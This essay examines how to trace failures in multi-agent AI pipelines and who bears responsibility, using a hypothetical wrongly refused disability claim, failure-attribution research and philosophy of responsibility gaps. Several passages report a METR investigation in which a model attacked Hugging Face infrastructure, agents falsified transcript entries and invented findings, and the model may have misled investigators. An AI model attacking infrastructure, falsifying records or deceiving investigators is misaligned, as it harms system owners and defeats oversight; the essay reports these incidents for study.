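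The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Australia's government plans a 2027 bill that would make reporting compulsory, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. For now, it is largely up to the company whether an Australian agency hears about a breach like this one.

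### Naming the faulty step automatically

People can't read a thousand long transcripts in a week, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the source of a failure. In *automated failure attribution*, a program receives the record of a failed run and identifies the agent and the step responsible. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the responsible step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure.

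In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents worked together, and labelled each failure with the agent and step at fault. They then tested three methods of identifying these from the logs. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the exact step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

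Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the step, because one agent may act many times. If the benefits office's orchestrating agent acted ten times on a claim, an investigator who knew only that it was at fault would still have ten steps to examine. The 14.2 per cent figure can't be applied to the office's chain, though, because the difficulty depends partly on the number of steps. A random guess would be right 20 per cent of the time among five steps, but only 2 per cent of the time among fifty. The benchmark also consists of tasks that the agents had plainly failed, whereas a dispute over a refused disability benefit may be about whether the refusal was a failure.

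*ReplayRCA* (October 2026) still describes the reported step accuracies on this benchmark as low. Much of the 2026 work changed the task, so its results can't be ranked against the 2025 figures. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses a new set of failures and, besides exact matches, counts a prediction as correct if it falls within a fixed number of steps of the right one. That may be good enough for an engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway. In file 4411, however, adjacent steps belong to different parties, so a near miss could attribute an error by the vendor's letter model to the caseworker.

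*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a benchmark for which researchers replay successful runs up to a certain point and then insert an error. They know where the error is because they put it there, so the annotation isn't in dispute. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, as with errors planted to test human reviewers.

METR's experience shows the risk of relying on such tools alone. Its investigators delegated much of their reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. METR still thought the investigation would have been infeasible in the time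 available without the agents. An automated attribution is best treated as a lead that someone then has to test.

### Changing one step and running it again

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that attributing a failure to an agent's earlier history requires running a version in which that history is changed. *ReplayRCA* accordingly credits a diagnosis only if changing the step it names changes the outcome, instead of comparing the diagnosis with an annotated answer. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the model redo one step and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its method has so far passed tests on artificial cases in which the researchers knew the true cause.

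A single rerun proves little, because a language model's output can vary between runs. *ReplayRCA* therefore compares each altered run with a placebo, a rerun that keeps the original action. In file 4411, an investigator could run the scoring and letter models twenty times from the original summary and twenty times from one that restores "on a good day". Suppose the original summary produces a draft refusal in 17 runs and the corrected summary in 6 (all the figures here are invented). That would be strong evidence that the missing words mattered. A single award after the correction could have been luck, because the original summary also produced an award in three runs.

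Rerunning everything from the start would be harder to interpret, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), which studies how agents manage the information they carry from step to step, makes this point and instead edits the information available at one decision point. The rerun also has to begin from the same conditions as the original. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* focuses on which restored runs are faithful enough to analyse. If the claimant's earnings have changed since November, a fresh search of the earnings database would spoil the comparison, so the investigator should use the stored result.

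Some failures have no single decisive step. Another claim might contain two errors, a wrong walking distance and a missing psychiatric report, and receive a score of 0.31. Correcting the distance alone would raise the score to 0.42, and adding the report alone would raise it to 0.44. Doing both would raise it to 0.56, above the threshold of 0.5. An investigator who corrected only one error at a time would conclude that neither had changed the outcome.

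*Causal Agent Replay* handles such interactions with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each step's contribution over the possible orders of correction. For this score, it would attribute 0.115 of the 0.25 rise to the distance and 0.135 to the report. Those shares don't show that the claimant needed both corrections. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) therefore looks for the smallest sets of changes that would repair a failure, and distinguishes errors that must be fixed together from errors where fixing any one is enough.

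File 4411 may be of the second kind. Either a better summary or a caseworker who opened the doctor's report might have prevented the refusal. *ReplayRCA* notes that a change that prevents a failure need not be at the earliest cause, so both changes would pass its test. The vendor and the caseworker could each truthfully say that the other might have prevented the refusal.

Caseworker 7's decision can't be rerun, because she now knows how the case turned out. The office could give copies of the file to caseworkers who haven't seen it, some with the original draft and some with the corrected one. This would show how caseworkers in general respond to the missing words, which would help in redesigning the process but is only indirect evidence of how she responded.

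The acting model may also be unavailable to investigators. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, so METR could not question it or run it again. OpenAI did build a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation. It reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's surrounding software and standing instructions. The setting evidently matters a great deal, but OpenAI changed the software and instructions together, so we can't tell from this figure how much each contributed.

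### The odds of a complete chain

All of this assumes that the records exist. Suppose a refusal has five links (the summary, score, letter, approval and payment) and the office has a 95 per cent chance of recovering the record of each. If the losses are independent, the chance of recovering the whole chain is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. With a 90 per cent chance for each link, it falls to 59 per cent. To recover 95 per cent of whole chains, the office would need about a 99 per cent chance of recovering each record.

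Independence means that losing one record doesn't make losing another more likely. This assumption is doubtful when the same server stores all five. At the other extreme, the server might lose every record on one working day in twenty and none on the other days. Each link would still be recoverable 95 per cent of the time, but all five would be kept or lost together.

| Chance of recovering each link | Whole chain, independent losses | Whole chain, one shared fault |
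|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 95% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 90% |

The shared fault looks better in the table because its losses fall on fewer claims. If each record independently had a 0.95 chance of surviving, 2,262 of 10,000 claims a month would be incomplete, but 2,036 of those would lack only one record. An investigator can often infer a single missing record from its neighbours, for example from a letter that repeats the score. The failed server would leave only 500 claims incomplete, but none of them would have a record of any step.

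A record and its backup can fail for the same reason. If two copies fail independently and each is recoverable 95 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one survives is 99.75 per cent. If both pass through the same faulty logging software, the chance stays at 95 per cent. Logs may be most likely to fail when the office most needs them, because an overload that makes agents malfunction can also stop the logging. A recovery rate measured on ordinary days would then be too high for the claims under investigation.

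Most of METR's transcripts lacked a little of the agent's activity, partly because of container resets, which return an agent's working environment to an earlier state. Surviving records can also be false. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified as experiments. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out tampering that left no trace.

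METR estimated its coverage by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that produced each one. It concluded that it had a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The benefits office could do the same with 100 stopped payments, trying to trace each back to a person with the power to stop it. Counting the complete chains avoids assuming that losses are independent. The sample should include days when a system broke down, even if that makes the result look worse.

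## Whether a complete trace makes someone responsible

Suppose the benefits office recovers every record in file 4411, including the doctor's report, caseworker 7's approval and the delegation she acted under. The refusal is legally the decision of the head of the service, whose power caseworker 7 exercised. It may still be unfair to blame either of them, and neither may be able to explain why the office refused the claim.

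### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had suitable control over it, which means they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose between alternatives. For an ordinary machine, control is judged by the operating manual. The operator is responsible for using the machine as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine behaves differently from that description. Sometimes nobody had control. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, society blames no one and shares the cost.

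Machines that keep learning in use upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of its normal operation, not defects. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap", in which nobody has enough control over a machine to take responsibility for what it does.

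The argument fits the benefits office less well than it fits the lift. Release 4.2 of the summary model stays the same until the vendor replaces it, so the office can test it. If trial summaries sometimes drop the words "on a good day", nobody can predict which claimants will suffer, but the office knows some will. Whoever switches the model on knowing this controls the risk, though not each individual error. Matthias makes a similar allowance in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

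In another footnote, he describes a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist, and considers having an expert check every result. He objects that if this were possible, nobody would need the machine. Likewise, an office with enough staff to decide each claim from the original documents would have much less reason to buy the models.

### Four gaps instead of one

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) treats the problem Matthias described as only one of four. His concern was *culpability*, meaning blame for wrongdoing that someone intended, foresaw or could have controlled. In file 4411, nobody is culpable if caseworker 7 and the vendor both have good excuses. The caseworker might say that the summary looked complete, and the vendor might say that it had told customers to check summaries against the source.

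*Moral accountability* is a person's ability to explain their reasons to someone else in ordinary conversation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient why a system arrived at a diagnosis. Caseworker 7 would be in the same position if the claimant phoned to ask about the 0.31.

Bovens describes *public accountability* as accountability to a forum. It is difficult to achieve here partly because digital systems have moved discretion away from caseworkers who meet the public, towards the programmers who turn legislation into software and the analysts who handle the data. Many of these people work for private companies that are not politically accountable.

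*Active responsibility* is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm. A manager may not realise that omissions in the summaries are her concern, or she may realise it but lack the training or courage to act.

A complete trace helps most with public accountability, because it can lead a tribunal to the person who set the threshold at 0.5. It helps less with culpability, and may show that everyone took reasonable care. It usually comes too late for active responsibility, unless someone reads the records before the harm occurs.

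### Whether the gap matters

Some philosophers accept that such gaps exist but see little reason to worry. According to Champagne's *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Peter Königs holds that they need not be a problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) associates Königs with the view that existing institutions can absorb any remaining uncertainty. For the benefits office, these would include the appeal tribunal and the public budget that pays the arrears.

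Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss Simpson and Müller's comparison of AI with bridges. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that no one is to blame. The same could hold for AI if its use reduces risk overall, exposes no individual to more danger than necessary, and keeps failures as rare as the technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute. Engineers have agreed on what reasonable care means for bridges, but nobody has yet done so for AI.

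*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) goes further and denies that there are any gaps. On their view, either the harm is blameless or the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. Champagne objects that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This seems to be mainly an argument about the word "gap", and Königs could answer it by using a different word. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) also finds the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

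The relaxed view is fairly convincing about culpability. If an appeal corrects the refusal quickly and the claimant gets her arrears, the lack of a culprit may not matter much to her. But a causal explanation, which would be enough for a collapsed bridge, is not enough for a refusal, because the claimant is entitled to the grounds on which an official acted. Learning that everyone was careful doesn't provide those grounds.

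### Control, and the nearest person to blame

The main proposal for preventing responsibility gaps is *meaningful human control*, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) sets two conditions for it. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing* condition requires the system to be designed so that every outcome can be traced back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

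File 4411 fails the tracking condition, and would fail it even with a perfect set of logs. How far the claimant can walk on an ordinary day is a relevant fact, but the score didn't reflect it because the summary had left out the qualification.

The tracing condition is harder to assess. On a loose reading, a token with caseworker 7's name would be enough. The stricter reading in *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton 2026) requires someone with an appropriate moral understanding of what the system does. Caseworker 7 might not meet this requirement unless she knew that the summary model drops qualifying phrases. The person who understood this best could be an engineer at the vendor, who has no power to decide benefit claims. The office therefore needs to check both the tracing condition and the delegation, since the person with the required understanding may not be the one with authority to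 decide.

Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee a good result. Walton cites an example from Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven in which a commander knowingly deploys a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Both conditions for control are met because the weapon does what the commander wants, but the attack is still unlawful.

A trace that ends at a human can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Madeleine Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest operator may absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, protecting the system and its makers.

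Caseworker 7 fits this description only in part. She had the power to reject the letter and was free to open the doctor's report, but she had 8.4 minutes on average. Her name is on the approval, while the people who chose the workload, the model and the threshold appear in older records that a hurried investigator may never request. Before disciplining her, the office should find out what another competent caseworker would have caught in the same time.

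### The official who never judged

Walton considers a different person, who has plenty of control but doesn't use it. In his main example, a recruiter receives a shortlist from a system that predicts which applicants will be "high performers". She can override the ranking, and the firm knows she signed it off. But neither she nor anyone else has considered what makes someone a high performer in this job. Walton calls this an *answerability gap*. The firm can attribute the decision to several people, but none of them exercised the judgement they would have to answer for.

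He argues that someone must actually make that judgement, which covers the system's aims, the standards its outputs must meet, the checking and acceptance of an output, and the final form of the decision. In his view, being willing to endorse the result when asked is not enough. He founded a company that builds AI systems for small businesses. His paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it makes a conceptual argument without data on how often such gaps occur.

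The *Pintarich* tax case suggests that an official can be traceable and still have no reasons to give. The officer had no reasons for the sentence about interest because he had never decided to cancel the interest.

He could still explain why he had sent a letter without reading it. Caseworker 7 can likewise explain why she never opened the doctor's report. If she had time to read it and chose not to, the failure to judge is her fault, and having no opinion on the claim doesn't excuse it. If her workload made reading it impossible, the question should go to whoever set the workload. Someone may therefore be responsible for the lack of judgement even though nobody can give a reason for the refusal beyond the score.

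Walton's standard would be too demanding if it required officials to have made the rules they apply. A caseworker working on paper can answer for applying the test of being unable to work to the evidence, even though the legislature wrote that test. The benefits office is therefore better placed than the recruiter, who had no such test.

The score may bring the problem back if the vendor trained the model to predict what caseworkers had decided in earlier years. A low score would then mean that a claim resembles past refusals, which is not the statutory test. Even if the vendor had thought carefully about what the model should predict, Walton would still require someone to judge whether that choice suits the decision at hand. That seems right, but the office could make this judgment once for each system and type of claim rather than 10,000 times a month.

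He also accepts that it is reasonable to rely on a system with a good record, which complicates his position. Suppose the head of the service tests a model, examines its errors and decides to use it for simple awards. The head has exercised judgement and can defend the policy. But a claimant who asks why she was refused needs reasons specific to her case.

If the claimant appeals, another caseworker can read the whole file and decide the claim properly. The claimant then has a new decision with reasons, and someone who can defend them. But the office would mislead the tribunal if it presented those reasons as the reasons for the old decision.

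### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved that there is no acceptable way to divide responsibility among individuals beyond a certain level of AI autonomy. In their model, humans and AI systems influence one another and jointly produce outcomes, and each participant receives a share of responsibility for a type of outcome.

The shares must satisfy four axioms. *Attributability* allows participants a share only if their actions affected the probability of the outcome. The *foreseeability bound* limits each share to the probability of the outcome given what that participant knew and did. *Non-vacuity* requires at least one share to reach some minimum, so that responsibility isn't spread too thinly to matter. *Completeness* requires the shares to add up to 1.

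The theorem applies only when influence runs in a loop through at least one human and one AI system. The benefits office would have such a loop if the summary model revised its text in response to caseworker 7's comments, the scoring model then rescored the claim, and she commented again after seeing the new score. The theorem concerns outcomes that only members of the loop can affect.

The theorem uses two measures of autonomy, each running from 0 to 1. *Executive autonomy* is the probability that an AI system does something its human supervisor would not approve of. *Epistemic autonomy* is the extent to which the system's beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. The product of the two is the system's *compound autonomy*, and the theorem takes the lowest value among the AI systems in the loop. The central step in the proof shows that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability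 above 1 minus that lowest value.

If both measures are 0.9 for each AI system in a loop of three, the calculation is:

```text
compound autonomy          0.9 × 0.9  = 0.81
threshold                  1 − 1/3    = 0.667
limit on each share        1 − 0.81   = 0.19
limit on all three shares  3 × 0.19   = 0.57
left unassigned            1 − 0.57   = 0.43
```

The shares must add up to 1, but their total cannot exceed 0.57, so no division satisfies the axioms. If the smallest loop has *n* members, this happens whenever compound autonomy exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, the threshold Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon.

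These are extreme values. An executive autonomy of 0.9 means that the system acts outside what its supervisor would approve nine times in ten, and few offices would keep using such a system. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's medical example, the two AI systems in the loop have executive autonomies of 0.30 and 0.25, and the lower compound autonomy is 0.175, far below the threshold.

The formula also has a strange consequence. The table keeps compound autonomy at 0.81 and changes only the size of the smallest loop.

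| Members of the loop | Threshold | Limit on all shares together | Left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.833 | 1.14 | 0 |

The problem of many hands suggests that if an office with three participants in the loop added three more, it would be harder to hold any of them responsible.

The model also lets software bear responsibility. In the loop of three, caseworker 7 can bear at most 0.19 of the responsibility, so if only humans can answer for a decision, 0.81 is unassigned instead of 0.43. The same difficulty arises below the threshold, where the physician in the medical example can bear at most 0.825 for an outcome of the loop and the rest has to go to the software.

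Tibebu and Shemtaga maintain that audits and transparency cannot remove the gap if the level of autonomy stays fixed. But they acknowledge that transparency can reduce epistemic autonomy in their model. If epistemic autonomy falls from 0.9 to 0.7 in the loop of three, compound autonomy falls to 0.63, below the threshold. An office would see this as transparency solving the problem.

### A missing term in the proof

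The limit of 0.19 depends on a doubtful step. The proof sketch limits the *mutual information* between what a participant knows and the outcome, or how much that knowledge reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It then uses this limit as grounds for saying that the participant can't assign the outcome a high probability. This does not follow, because an outcome can be almost certain whatever the participant knows.

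Suppose a loop refuses 95 out of 100 claims of a certain kind, and what caseworker 7 knows about a particular claim doesn't help her predict whether it will be one of the five exceptions. The mutual information is zero, but she can still foresee a refusal with a probability of 0.95. Suppose also that each member of the loop can change that probability slightly, so attributability holds. If all three foresee the refusal equally well, each can bear a third of the responsibility without breaking any axiom, as long as the required minimum is no higher than a third. The paper's assumptions don't appear to exclude this outcome.

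The missing term appears in the appendix, where one derivation limits a participant's foresight to the overall probability of the outcome plus an amount that depends on the participant's information. In this example, that limit would be at least 0.95. The derivation then combines this limit with the model of AI behaviour and returns to the original limit, dropping the overall probability without explanation.

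A longer proof in the same appendix limits how accurately one member of the loop can predict another's action. But caseworker 7 may be unable to predict any sentence of a letter and still be sure that the letter will be a refusal. The proof also treats every guess about the unpredictable part of an action as wrong, but a random guess between two options is right about half the time. The theorem might hold for a narrower class of outcomes, but the published proof doesn't establish it in general.

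The claim that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold has a related flaw. It holds only if the participants' limits add up to at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive this condition from a legal test of causation, which does not measure how well anyone foresaw the outcome. When an outcome is unlikely, the limits can add up to less than 1.

The benefits office's ordinary chain illustrates this, although the theorem doesn't cover it because it has no loop. Suppose the three models, the caseworker and the payment agent each put the probability of a wrongful refusal at 0.04. The foreseeability bound then limits their combined responsibility to 0.20, leaving 0.80 unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that chains without loops are always governable, and give the example of officials who review policy drafts and summaries from four AI systems. The bound could leave a gap there too,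 so it seems to cause much of the problem that they attribute to autonomy and loops.

The simulations don't help with this. Tibebu and Shemtaga generated 3,000 random synthetic systems and report a gap in every system above the threshold and in none below it. This result was guaranteed, because they calculated the gap with the same formula that defines the threshold. They say that the simulations test the model's internal consistency, not whether it fits real deployments.

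Their practical advice is sensible even without the theorem. Feedback can make it hard for people to predict the results of their own actions, so an office should avoid models that adapt to a caseworker's reactions while she is deciding a claim. A loop can also form over months, as when the Dutch benefits agency trained its risk model on the results of manual reviews. The theorem assumes that the pattern of influence stays fixed during a period the analyst chooses, so whether the Dutch case counts as a loop depends partly on the length of that period.

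### A share is not a probability

It is also unclear why the probability of an outcome should limit anyone's share of responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga appeal to the principle that people can be obliged to do only what they can do, and to legal rules that scale liability with the probability that the defendant caused the harm. Such rules help when someone is already ill and a court can't tell which of several polluters is responsible. They use the probability that a particular polluter caused the illness, whereas the foreseeability bound uses how likely the harm was beforehand.

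Suppose an official secretly shreds one in every hundred applications, chosen at random. Each claimant faces a 1 per cent risk, but nobody would say that the official bears only 1 per cent of the responsibility for an application he shredded. Limiting his responsibility to the probability of the outcome would also make it depend on how the outcome is described, even though his conduct is the same. The chance of losing a particular claimant's application is 1 per cent, while the chance of losing at least one of the month's 10,000 is practically 100 per cent.

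Foreseeability works better as a minimum condition for responsibility. A tribunal can ask whether a competent official would have recognised the risk and guarded against it. If so, the low probability of harm in any single case need not reduce the official's responsibility.

### Responsibility without personal fault

The law has several ways to make people answer or pay for harm they didn't foresee or personally cause. None would make the refusal in file 4411 a considered decision, but they can spare the claimant the consequences of an unresolved dispute over blame.

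The *Carltona* principle relies on ministerial responsibility, under which a minister has to answer to parliament even before anyone has traced the error. South Africa's communications minister apologised for the invented citations while still guessing at their cause. But a minister may know little about the case, the consequences depend on politics, and the claimant gets no money from an apology. Ministerial responsibility is also weak for independent bodies. Tasmania's Attorney-General, for example, distanced the government from the Parole Board's decisions.

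Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. It gives the injured person a defendant who can usually pay, and it eases some of the pressure on the caseworker. But it normally requires an employee to have committed a legal wrong, and software can't commit one. If caseworker 7 took reasonable care and only the summary model made a mistake, the office would normally not be vicariously liable. It might still be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising the model.

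Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. It commonly applies to manufacturers of defective products and gives them a reason to prevent errors that nobody could prove were negligent. The injured person still has to show a defect and a loss that the law covers. The EU's 2024 product liability directive treats software as a product and covers harm such as injury and property damage, but not a purely financial loss such as an unpaid benefit. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn more generally that changing liability rules can leave moral responsibility unaddressed. A vendor could pay compensation every year as a business cost while none of its staff feels obliged to fix the summaries.

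Joint and several liability lets an injured person recover the whole loss from any one of the parties liable for it. Suppose the refusal cost the claimant €6,000, the vendor and the office are both liable, and a court would attribute two thirds of the fault to the vendor. She can collect the full amount from the office without waiting for them to settle whether the summary or the approval mattered more. The office must then seek €4,000 from the vendor, and it bears the loss if the vendor is bankrupt.

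Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule to support completeness, but it fits their axioms poorly. Each party owes the claimant the whole amount, so the liabilities total 2 instead of 1. Nor is what a party owes limited by the probability it assigned to the harm. The rule still requires grounds for holding each party liable, and it doesn't specify who should have judged the claim.

The ordinary remedy for most wrongly refused benefits is simpler than any of these. A tribunal or the office replaces the decision, and the office pays the arrears. Neither step requires finding anyone at fault. The public bears the cost, as it does in Matthias's Mars accident, but the claimant may still never learn why the office refused her.

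The office could also decide before a failure who will answer for the summary model. Drawing on Thompson's proposal for named overseers, it could appoint an official to receive the test results and investigate patterns in the appeals. She would need the power to switch the model off, because otherwise her appointment would only give the office someone else to blame. If she ignored a known fault, the office could hold her responsible for that without proving that she foresaw the error in file 4411.
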